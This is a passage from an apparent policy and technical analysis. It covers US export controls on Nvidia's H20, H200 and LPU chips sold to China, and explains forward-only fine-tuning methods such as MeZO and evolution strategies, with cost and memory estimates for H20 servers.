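In July the Trump administration reversed course and signalled that it would allow sales, which Fortune (2025) describes as part of a truce in the trade war with China. The chip had not changed, and its usefulness for inference had been public knowledge since 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a commercial reason on CNBC that month, saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in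 China, an arrangement that does not control what buyers do with the chips.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20. By December, according to IFP, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another downgraded Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

None of this removed the chips Chinese companies already owned. IFP estimated in April 2025 that about a million H20s were in China, and in August 2026 LMSYS still described the chip as "available at scale".

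### The H200, and sales that mostly did not happen

President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025, and in November his administration decided against selling China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20. The United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its case-by-case review in January 2026.

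The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20 and the same link speed. It is a training chip by any definition. IFP noted that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. The controls now separated Nvidia's newest chips from its previous generation, and whether a chip suited training or inference no longer had much effect on whether it could be sold to China.

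The Commerce Department approved many more chips than Nvidia delivered. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Defense Department has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

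Deliveries to China had only recently begun in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. At Patel and Singh's prices, that is roughly 69,000 to 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the number approved. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits that estimate.

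Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same prices, they would be worth $18 billion to $21 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the figure is too high.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later a spokesperson said that shipments had stopped despite the earlier approvals. On the same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further limits on sales of older chips were needed, so a new US ban is an unlikely explanation. Beijing's import limits are more likely,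 though Nvidia has not confirmed that they are the cause.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had resigned as chief executive earlier that month and returned on 23 November. There is no sign that shipments had resumed by early December. On 3 December Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, mostly about smuggling and about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the "door must be slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also objected to Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In his opening statement, he did not distinguish chips for training from chips for running models.

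### The case against selling the H20, and the case for it

The most detailed case against the H20 came from IFP in April 2025, just before Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. IFP accepted that the chip was "not particularly fast" at training. It mainly argued that developers now needed inference to build capable models, through synthetic data and reinforcement learning, as well as to serve them. It added that the newest reasoning models gave better answers when they computed for longer. The H20, which was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, was therefore no longer harmless.

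IFP also pointed to the scale of the orders. The 1.3 million H20s on order would have more than doubled China's stock. Their combined arithmetic speed equals that of about 194,000 H200s, even though the H20 was designed to be slow at arithmetic. To stay within the supercomputer rule, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which IFP thought unlikely. Based on Tencent's own publications rather than a government finding, IFP also suspected that Tencent had already trained a large model on H20s in a facility that broke the rule.

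IFP proposed two possible changes to the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security could control any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of high-bandwidth memory that already needed a licence when sold separately. Or it could add memory bandwidth to its existing limits on TPP and performance density. The April letter did something like the second change, but only for Nvidia.

The 20% figure doesn't fully support IFP's argument, because it applies to writing answers at moderate batch sizes. The H20 is well suited to writing rollouts for reinforcement learning, but the developer must then score them and usually update the weights by backpropagation, which is slow on an H20. This weakens the claim that the H20 rivals an H100 for building models, but the chip can still contribute a great deal, especially if its owner has other chips for the updates.

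Nvidia and its allies in government argued mainly that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If those developers write their software for American chips, they remain customers, and the money and experience do not go to Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was still making this case in December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his view that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate that the United States is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". On this view, selling a weaker chip does little harm because American companies still get better chips first and in greater numbers.

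Some evidence supports this. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End*. If the argument is right, we would expect this after years of restrictions, although Huang has an obvious interest in saying so.

IFP replied that Huawei could not fill the gap. Its best chip in April 2025, the Ascend 910C, reportedly reached about 60% of the H100's speed at inference, and China could not make enough of them. In December 2025, IFP estimated China's AI chip output at 1–4% of US production for that year and 1–2% for 2026. If Chinese factories were already selling everything they could make, American chips would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei chips. IFP also expected Beijing to keep supporting domestic chips through purchasing rules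 whatever Washington did, so selling American chips to China would not create lasting dependence on them.

The two sides also disagreed about whether selling H20s to China would leave fewer chips for other buyers. IFP argued that factories had limited capacity and that each H20 took the place of a chip for an American or allied buyer. But Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because demand for the H20 had diminished, so chips and parts already made for China evidently had few other buyers. IFP's argument is stronger for future production, because that capacity is easier to redirect.

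Events since then have complicated both sides' arguments. IFP wrote in December 2025 that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the H200 and that Chinese companies would want large numbers. It calculated that unlimited sales would cut the American lead in AI computing power produced in 2026 from 21–49 times China's to 1.2–6.7 times. The companies did want the chips, judging by the applications for 3.4 million, but Beijing restricted imports, and Nvidia delivered well under 100,000 in the best-documented quarter. The outcome IFP feared did not happen, but American policy was only part of the reason.

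But Beijing's refusal also counts against Nvidia's argument. Washington had offered a much better chip than any made in China, and the Chinese government still limited its companies' use of it. Nvidia could reply that earlier bans had taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. That is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe what Beijing would have done without the 2022 controls.

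Fine-tuning played a small part in this debate. IFP listed it as one of the activities in which inference had become central, but based its case on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reasoning. Nvidia had no reason to bring it up. Neither side argued that a company could alter a model using inference computations alone.

### A chip made only for inference

The H20 is an imperfect test of how officials treat inference chips, because it is an ordinary GPU that can also train models, though slowly. Nvidia's language processing unit (LPU), a processor for running trained models, nearly provided a clearer test in 2026. Nvidia developed it using technology licensed from the start-up Groq in late 2025, in a deal worth $17 billion. In the products Nvidia showed in March 2026, LPUs work beside its Vera Rubin chips, which it cannot sell in China.

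That month Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Standard, that Nvidia was preparing a version of the Groq chips for China, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of the two said the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for the Chinese market, but could be adapted to work with other systems. The chips were expected in May.

In August The Information reported, citing two Nvidia employees, that small shipments of the LPU to China would begin by the end of the year and that several customers had placed orders. It described the chip as designed for Chinese customers and compliant with US rules. Nvidia had reportedly changed the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China. Nvidia denied the story the same day. A spokesperson quoted by Deccan Chronicle called the reporting "incorrect" and said that Nvidia had no LPU sales in China and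 "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap".

The denial directly contradicts The Information's account. It is easier to reconcile with the March account, because a standard LPU sold in China with different software would not need to be a China-specific product. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters before the March story appeared. The public evidence consists of anonymous sources and a narrowly worded statement from Nvidia, and no sale has been confirmed.

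A licensing decision would have been the most informative part, but none is known. Neither report gave the LPU's arithmetic speed, which the published limits depend on, so The Information's claim that the chip complied with the rules is hard to check. If it did fall below the limits, Nvidia could have sold it without the government deciding whether inference chips deserve lighter treatment.

An H20 can run backpropagation, so its owner can fine-tune models without any new method. The owner of an LPU that ran only forward passes would need a new method, forward-only fine-tuning. Whether it worked would depend on practical matters that neither report covers, such as how quickly the chip could load altered weights.

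### How officials used the distinction

Officials relied on the distinction between training and inference only when it served another purpose. In 2023 they wrote limits to control training, and the H20 could still be sold. In April 2025 they restricted the H20 based on its memory and interconnect bandwidth, but the reason they gave was its possible use in supercomputers. They reversed that decision three months later during trade talks, and by December they were willing to allow sales of the H200, which is good at both training and inference. That is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of allowing chips for inference and blocking chips for training.

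The decisions are much weaker evidence on whether the controls limited fine-tuning, because export records don't show what buyers ran on the chips. About a million H20s were already in China before the April 2025 requirement, along with older H800s and whatever chips Chinese companies rented abroad, so these companies still had access to chips that could run a modest fine-tuning job. Export figures also can't show whether a company with only H20s would find fine-tuning too slow, or whether a forward-only method would make it easier. Those questions depend on how the methods work and how much arithmetic and memory they need.

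## How fine-tuning works with forward passes alone

An engineer who can only run a model can still find out how to improve it by changing the weights slightly, running it again and comparing the results. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so forward-only methods change all of them at once in a random direction.

### Two forward passes and a random direction

The simplest zeroth-order method is older than language models. J. C. Spall described it in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. One step goes like this:

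1. Draw a random direction *z*, a list with one random number for each weight.
2. Add σ*z* to the weights *w*, where σ is a small number, and compute the loss on a batch of text.
3. Subtract σ*z* from the original weights instead, and compute the loss on the same batch.
4. Divide the difference by the distance between the two points, which gives the slope of the loss along *z*:

 *c* = [*L*(*w* + σ*z*) − *L*(*w* − σ*z*)] / 2σ

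5. Move the weights along *z*, downhill: *w* ← *w* − η*cz*, where η is the learning rate.

Take a model with two weights and the loss *L* = (*w*₁ − 2)² + (*w*₂ − 1)². The weights start at (0, 0), where the loss is 5 and the true gradient is (−4, −2). Suppose the random direction is (1, −1) and σ is 0.1. The loss is 4.82 at (0.1, −0.1) and 5.22 at (−0.1, 0.1), so *c* = −0.40 / 0.2 = −2. The estimated gradient is −2 × (1, −1) = (−2, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.2, −0.2) and the loss falls to 4.68.

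The loss is lowest at (2, 1), so the second weight moved the wrong way, but the step still reduced the loss. A true gradient step with the same learning rate would have reduced it to 3.20. If the random direction had been (1, 1), the estimate would have been (−6, −6). The average of the two estimates is (−4, −2), exactly the true gradient, so the estimates are right on average even though each one is poor.

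### Storing a seed instead of a direction

The direction *z* has as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing it would double the memory that inference needs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MeZO that avoids this. A computer generates its random numbers with a formula, so the same starting number, or seed, always gives the same sequence. MeZO stores only the seed and regenerates *z* each time it has to add σ*z*, subtract 2σ*z*, restore the original weights or make the update.

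All these changes happen in the memory that already holds the weights. The chip stores no gradients or intermediate results for a backward pass. In practice, MeZO changes a whole weight matrix at a time, which takes extra memory equal to the size of the largest matrix, or 0.86 GB for a model with 66 billion weights.

Seeds also make the result of a run very small to store. Anyone with the original model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the first seed and the value of *c* at each step, without the training data or any forward passes. For a run of 20,000 steps, at two bytes per step, the stored values take up about 40 kilobytes.

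### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) try a whole population of random changes before each update. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with billions of weights. One iteration has four steps:

1. Make *N* altered versions of the model, each with weights *w* + σ*z*ᵢ for its own random direction *z*ᵢ.
2. Have each version answer the same problems, and record its average reward *R*ᵢ.
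3. Turn the rewards into standard scores, *s*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, so that versions with above-average rewards score above zero.
4. Add up the directions, weighted by their scores:

 *w* ← *w* + (α/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here α sets the step size. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 with σ = 0.001. Earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights.

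The reward can be anything that produces a number, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward like that has no useful slope. As a weight changes, the reward stays the same and then suddenly jumps. ES instead follow the slope of the average reward over a cloud of nearby models, *J*(*w*) = E[*R*(*w* + σ*z*)], which changes smoothly even where *R* jumps. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the slope as

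∇*J*(*w*) = (1/σ) E[*R*(*w* + σ*z*) *z*]

The right-hand side contains only rewards and random directions, and the weighted sum in step 4 estimates it up to a scaling factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning also works with right-or-wrong rewards, but it has to backpropagate through the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

ES also need very little communication. In Sarkar and colleagues' algorithm, every machine has all the seeds, tests its own altered model and sends the others only its score. Each machine then regenerates all the directions from the seeds and makes the same update. For a population of 30, the seeds and scores come to a few hundred bytes per iteration, compared with 140 GB for one set of gradients from a 70-billion-weight model. Each machine must still hold a whole model.

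Very small populations can fail because standard scores discard the size of the differences in reward, a problem unrelated to the number of weights. With two members, the scores are always +1 and −1, however large or small the difference in reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies this loss of scale as a cause of failure in small populations. It also finds that training stalls when rewards are so sparse that almost every pair of altered models receives the same reward.

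### Many altered models in one batch

A population of altered models loses the benefit of batching because each model has its own weights, which the chip must read separately. Qiu and colleagues' method keeps chips busy by giving each altered model hundreds of problems at a time, but this limits how many directions the method can try.

Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, removes most of the extra reading. For a weight matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns, it builds each random change from two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, with *r* columns each:

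*E* = *AB*ᵀ / √*r*

The altered layer then computes

(*W* + σ*E*)*x* = *Wx* + (σ/√*r*) *A*(*B*ᵀ*x*)

Every member of the population uses the same *W*, so the chip can process all of them in one batch and add a small correction for each. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-one change has 16,384 numbers instead of the 67 million in a full random change. Each correction has the same form as LoRA matrices, but the final update can have a higher rank because it sums *N* rank-*r* changes, giving a rank of up to *Nr*.

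When the reward is locally linear, low-rank changes to a large matrix give only slightly noisier gradient estimates than full random changes. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that with full random changes, the variance of the estimate for one *m* by *n* matrix is *mn* + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. Changes of rank *r* add 2(*m* + *n* + 1)/*r* to that multiplier. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank one, this increases the variance by 0.098%.

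Low-rank updates also have a small bias. Kaya and Hashemi proved that the average update can differ from the gradient of the smoothed reward, and they built an example, with large random changes and a sharply varying reward, in which the update pushes the weights away from the best point. The bias disappears when the reward is quadratic and otherwise shrinks roughly in proportion to σ²/*r*, so it should matter little for the small changes that fine-tuning uses.

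Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, ran the two-point method on ordinary serving software. A MeZO-style step normally rewrites all the weights four times. Their system, Infer-ZO, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the random changes and accumulated updates as thin matrices. It sends each evaluation to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, as a request with its own adapter. Since the shared weights never change, fine-tuning requests and customers' requests can share a batch. The main difference is that a fine-tuning request returns a loss, while a customer's request goes on to generate text.

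Li and Ding keep one of the two thin matrices, *V*, fixed for a stretch of steps, so that the updates *UV*ᵀ add up to a single matrix times *V*ᵀ. The thin matrices then gain columns only when *V* changes, not at every step. With rank two and a new *V* every 500 steps, a run of 20,000 steps ends with a total rank of 80.

In tests on a 14-billion-weight model, a complete training step took about 1% longer than the same inference without training. A company could therefore fine-tune on a system set up only to serve customers, using nearly the same computation. Both EGGROLL and Infer-ZO still need a forward pass for every altered model, so arithmetic speed remains a limit.

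### Updating quantised weights

In a 4-bit quantised model, each weight can take only 16 values. Fine-tuning usually calls for changes much smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so rounding turns them into zero.

Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026), in *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, solved this by carrying the rounding error forward. At step *t*, with estimated gradient *g*ₜ and leftover error *e*ₜ₋₁, the method computes

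*u*ₜ = α*g*ₜ + γ*e*ₜ₋₁
Δ*W*ₜ = Round(*u*ₜ)
*e*ₜ = *u*ₜ − Δ*W*ₜ

Suppose each update should raise a weight by 0.2 steps and γ is 1. The running total reaches 0.2 and then 0.4, which both round to zero. At the third update it reaches 0.6, so the weight goes up by one step and −0.4 carries over. After that, the weight rises by one step every five updates, which matches the intended average. Xu and colleagues set γ slightly below 1 so that old errors fade. At γ = 0.9, constant updates of less than 0.05 steps never add up to enough to change the weight, so very weak signals are still lost.

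Storing the leftover errors at 16 bits each would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights. The method therefore stores only the seeds and rewards of recent iterations and recalculates the errors from them at each update. Fifty iterations are enough at γ = 0.9, because by then an error has shrunk to about half a percent of its original size. This saves memory but requires more computation, since the chip must regenerate the random changes for all fifty iterations.

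The random changes themselves must fit the 16 values, so Xu and colleagues round them up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. They adapted this from earlier work, including *QuZO* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned with 4-bit and 8-bit forward passes but did not carry errors forward.

Other methods leave the rounded weights unchanged. Quantised models store scale factors, which are ordinary decimal numbers that convert the whole-number weights back to their real size. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* presents a method that adjusts these scale factors. In *ZO-Act*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) freeze the rounded weights and train small matrices beside them, as LoRA does, but with forward passes only. Quantisation is therefore not a serious barrier to changing a model's behaviour.

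### The dimension objection

The main theoretical objection is that each evaluation returns a single number, while the model has billions of weights. Wang, Chen and Tang point out in *CurvZO* that this makes it hard even to choose which weights are worth changing. In the two-weight example, two directions at right angles were enough to recover the gradient. A model with 7 billion weights would need 7 billion such directions, and with fewer the estimate is noisy.

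In Dong and colleagues' analysis, the noise in the estimate, measured as variance, is (*k* + 1)/*q* times the squared length of the true gradient, where *k* is the number of values being adjusted and *q* is the number of random directions. Almost all of a random direction is irrelevant, because with 7 billion weights, the component along the gradient is typically about 1/84,000 of the direction's length.

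Noise slows training because it forces smaller steps. Malladi and colleagues show that, with one direction per step, the estimate's expected squared length is *d* times that of the gradient, where *d* is the number of weights. If the loss could curve steeply in every direction, the largest safe learning rate would be *d* times smaller than with backpropagation. A 7-billion-weight model might then need 7 billion steps to match one backpropagation step. *Hyper-ES* (2026) similarly argues that using ES to search directly over all the weights is "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of large language models, and that the search should move to a much smaller space.

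Dong and colleagues also search a smaller space. They run one batch of text through the model, find the main patterns in each layer's inputs and allow only changes that act on those patterns. This reduces *k* and therefore the noise, but the method can no longer make improvements outside the chosen space.

### The reply: few directions matter

Malladi and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that a pretrained model's loss curves sharply in only a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. If so, the noise in a random step mostly moves the weights in ways that hardly affect the loss, rather than doing harm in every direction as the objection assumes.

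Malladi and colleagues used the *effective rank* of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The effective rank is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. For example, if the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.00000001 in 7 billion others, the effective rank is 71. They proved that if the effective rank near the current weights is at most *r*, the slowdown compared with backpropagation is proportional to *r* instead of *d*, the number of weights. Using *n* directions per step reduces the slowdown to roughly *r*/*n*.

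The proof assumes that the curvature stays low in effective rank throughout a region around the current weights, and that the model has already had substantial training on something close to the new task. Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of a large model, because that would have taken too much computation. They relied on studies of other networks and on earlier findings that fine-tuning can succeed by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case in which researchers improved a model's mathematical reasoning by training only 13 parameters.

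Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO was not much faster when it trained only small added matrices, as in LoRA, than when it trained all the weights. This suggests that the number of trained values does not set the speed. If it did, training only the small matrices should have been far faster.

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) made 240 random changes for each model and task, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and calculated how much the best of *N* changes would improve the reward. The gain levelled off at about 30 to 40 changes. Any best-of-*N* curve flattens eventually, but larger models also did not need larger populations of changes, which is more telling. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 0.5-billion-weight model needed a population of at least 32 to keep improving, while models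 with 1.5 and 3 billion weights did about as well with 16.

Liang and colleagues concluded that ES work because a small population is likely to include some improved models. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this can't be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, the model kept improving even during long periods when nearly every altered version did worse than the model itself.

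Their explanation starts from the fact that random directions in a very large space all have almost the same length. Every altered model therefore loses a similar amount from being moved away from the current weights, and subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences still show which directions are better. The weighted sum then combines them into a much shorter step than any of the individual changes. In simplified form, the expected gain from one update is

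gain ≈ α*G* − α² tr(*Q*) / 2*N*

*G* is the slope of the reward, reduced somewhat by noise in the scores, and tr(*Q*) is the sum of the curvatures. A larger population leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second, which is the penalty for moving in irrelevant directions. Once that penalty is small, adding members helps little. In the Sudoku runs, this happened at a population of about 30. The model still moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, but this did little harm because the reward was nearly flat in most of those directions.

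This is strong evidence that the number of weights alone does not make forward-only fine-tuning impractical. It is weaker evidence that the slowdown is small, because tiny curvatures can add up over billions of directions. Liang and colleagues observed runs in which the reward rose, peaked and then fell, which they attribute to random drift building up in the nearly flat directions. An engineer can limit this drift by stopping early, enlarging the population or taking smaller steps, but the last two require more forward passes.

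### Why pretraining is harder

Pretraining starts from random weights, so the assumption that the model has already trained on something similar fails. In Malladi and colleagues' preliminary experiments, even for fine-tuning, MeZO worked only when a prompt phrased the task to resemble ordinary text, which brought it closer to what the model had learned in pretraining.

Pretraining with forward passes alone is also difficult because each evaluation supplies so little information. A seed and 40 kilobytes of recorded slopes are enough to rebuild a model after 20,000 MeZO steps, so everything the model learned from the new data must fit into those 40 kilobytes. That may be plenty to specialise a model or change its manner, because the weights already contain the necessary knowledge. But pretraining a 70-billion-weight model means setting all 140 GB of weights from scratch, and forward-only methods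 would need far more evaluations to supply much more information.

Pretraining without backpropagation is possible on a small scale. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 weights from random initial weights, using a population of 16. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576, and concluded that two-point methods are unsuitable for pretraining because pretraining needs such large populations. Forward-only methods are therefore a much more direct challenge to the modification version of the premise than to the strong version.

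### From the cost of a step to the cost of a run

Theory predicts the compute needed for one step fairly exactly. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a two-point step takes four operations per weight per token, while a backpropagation step on the same text takes six. The difference can be larger in reinforcement learning, because both methods must generate answers. If each uses 30 answers per problem, ES needs about two operations per weight for each generated token, while the usual method needs two to generate the token and six more to learn from it.

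The number of steps is much harder to predict. In the proofs, it depends on an effective rank that nobody has measured for a large model and that may change as the weights change. *FZOO* (2025), which proposes a faster zeroth-order method, states that methods like MeZO usually need tens of times more steps than backpropagation with Adam. If the two-point method took 30 times as many steps with the same batch size, it would need 20 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation, even though each step needs less.

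The theory also assumes that the model stays in a region where few directions matter. This is more plausible for a small adjustment than for a long run meant to teach the model new abilities. Results on models of up to 7 billion weights also do not establish that the effective rank stays low in models a hundred times larger. Any estimate of total training time therefore has to combine the number of steps measured in experiments with the time a forward pass takes on a particular chip.

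## Calculations: what forward-only fine-tuning needs on permitted chips

The example worked through here is a server of eight H20s and a model with 70 billion weights. Except where a source is named, the figures are calculations from published specifications, not measurements. They rest on four assumptions:

- The model has the dimensions of Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers per token. Weights and gradients take two bytes each.
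- The server has 768 GB of memory, 32 TB per second of memory bandwidth and a peak speed of 1,184 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
- The chips reach 40% of peak speed when they train or score fixed texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "above 40%" as the target for training.
- Only arithmetic on the weights counts, unless stated otherwise. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, adds work that grows with the length of the text.

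### Memory

| Method | Bytes per weight | Memory before intermediate results | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation with Adam | 16 | 1,120 GB | 12 |
| The same, with every value at 16 bits | 8 | 560 GB | 6 |
| Forward-only, keeping Adam's averages at 16 bits | 6 | 420 GB | 5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | just over 2 | 145 GB | 2 |
| Forward-only, storing only seeds | 2 | 140 GB | 2 |
| Forward-only on a 4-bit model | 0.5 | 35 GB | 1 |

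*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on spreading training across many chips, breaks down the 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for Adam's two running averages. At that rate, the 70-billion-weight model needs twelve H20s, which take up two servers. Intermediate results need additional memory. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) gives 239 GB for a model with 13 billion weights, or 18 bytes per weight, and *FZOO* gives 633 GB for one with 30 billion, or 21 bytes per weight. At those rates, the 70-billion-weight model would need 14 to 16 H20s, which still fit in two servers.

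A company with only one server could store everything at 16 bits. This would take the 560 GB shown in the table, which matches the total in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and leave over 200 GB for intermediate results. But training could become unstable without the more precise copy of the weights, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) treats as a requirement for stability.

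With LoRA, the gradients and optimiser state for the small added matrices bring the total to only about 145 GB. LoRA also needs memory for intermediate results, but an engineer who recomputes most of them needs to store little more than the input to each layer. These inputs take about 1.3 MB per token, or 5 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens, which fits in the 47 GB that two H20s have left.

In this example, forward-only fine-tuning needs ten fewer chips than full backpropagation but no fewer than LoRA. Quantising the model to 4 bits doesn't change the comparison with LoRA, which then takes about 40 GB and also fits on one H20. LoRA does need more chips for very long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the stored layer inputs reach 168 GB, so LoRA needs four H20s, while a forward-only method still needs two. Both fit in an eight-chip server.

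### Data sent between chips

H20 chips in the same server can each send 450 GB per second, so sending a full 140 GB gradient takes about a third of a second. The official link speed of 900 GB per second is the total for both directions, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains for the same figure on the H100.

Links between servers are slower and vary widely. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, when *N* copies of a model average their gradients by the usual ring method, each copy sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient. With two copies, each sends 140 GB. Ant Group's H20 servers, with four 400-gigabit network cards each, could send that in 0.7 seconds. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on H20 and H800 servers with only 5 GB per second between machines. At that speed, the same transfer would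 take 28 seconds.

| What each of two copies sends per step | Size | At 5 GB per second | Over a 100-megabit internet connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 140 GB | 28 seconds | 3.1 hours |
| LoRA gradient | 0.56 GB | 0.1 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Seed and score | under 20 bytes | almost nothing | almost nothing |

How much a 28-second exchange matters depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. Eight H20s take 89 seconds to process a batch of 100,000 tokens, so the exchange would add about a third to each step if the chips could not compute and exchange data at the same time. Eight H200s finish the same batch in 13 seconds and would then spend most of their time waiting. Slow links therefore matter less on H20s because the chips compute more slowly, so a method that barely uses the links has less benefit there.

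### Arithmetic and time

Full backpropagation on one billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At 40% of peak, eight H20s perform about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and finish in 10.3 days. This estimate counts only arithmetic. A company using the 16-byte version of Adam would need a second server for memory, and the two would finish in half the time.

A two-point step takes four operations per weight per token, while backpropagation takes six. If a forward-only run needs *m* times as many tokens to reach the same result, it uses 4*m* operations for every six in backpropagation, so it saves arithmetic only if *m* is below 1.5.

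| Method | One billion tokens | Ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 10.3 days | 2.5 hours |
| LoRA | 6.9 days | 1.7 hours |
| Two-point, same number of tokens | 6.8 days | 1.6 hours |
| Two-point, 1.5 times as many tokens | 10.3 days | 2.5 hours |
| Two-point, 5 times | 34 days | 8.2 hours |
| Two-point, 10 times | 68 days | 16 hours |
| Two-point, 30 times | 205 days | 49 hours |

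The column headings give the tokens that backpropagation would process. All the times are for eight H20s.

LoRA is harder to match than full fine-tuning because it uses about a third less compute per token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the saving. Half of the computation in the backward pass carries the error signal back, and the other half computes the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the gradient for the frozen weights and adds a little work for its own matrices. For an *N* by *N* weight matrix and rank *R*, it needs 2*N*² + 6*NR* multiply-and-add computations per token instead of 3*N*². With *N* = 8,192 and *R* = 16, the total is 67% of full fine-tuning, or just over four operations per weight per token. A two-point method uses about the same compute per token, so it has to learn from about as few tokens as LoRA to match it.

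If memory is short and the engineer recomputes intermediate results, full backpropagation rises to eight operations per weight per token and LoRA to six, which raises their break-even points to 2 and 1.5. *FZOO* also implies a break-even point of 2 against Adam, because it counts a backward pass as three forward passes instead of two. Testing more directions per step lowers the break-even point. FZOO's method uses nine forward passes per step, or 18 operations per weight per token, so it saves arithmetic only if it needs less than a third as many tokens as full backpropagation.

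### A poor match for the H20

These figures count against the idea that supervised fine-tuning on the H20 depends on forward-only methods. Such methods need less memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the H20 has in plenty, but may need more arithmetic, which it does slowly. An engineer who wants to save memory on a server of H20s can use LoRA, which fits on the same two chips.

The H20's slow arithmetic makes forward-only fine-tuning wasteful but still affordable. At the rental price Yan and colleagues use, $1.85 an hour for an H20, full backpropagation on a billion tokens costs about $3,600, and a forward-only run with 30 times as many tokens costs about $73,000. A company could finish the longer run in ten days by spreading it over 20 servers, since the copies of the model exchange almost no data. If the backpropagation run used only ten million tokens, a forward-only run with 30 times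 as many would take a single server about two days.

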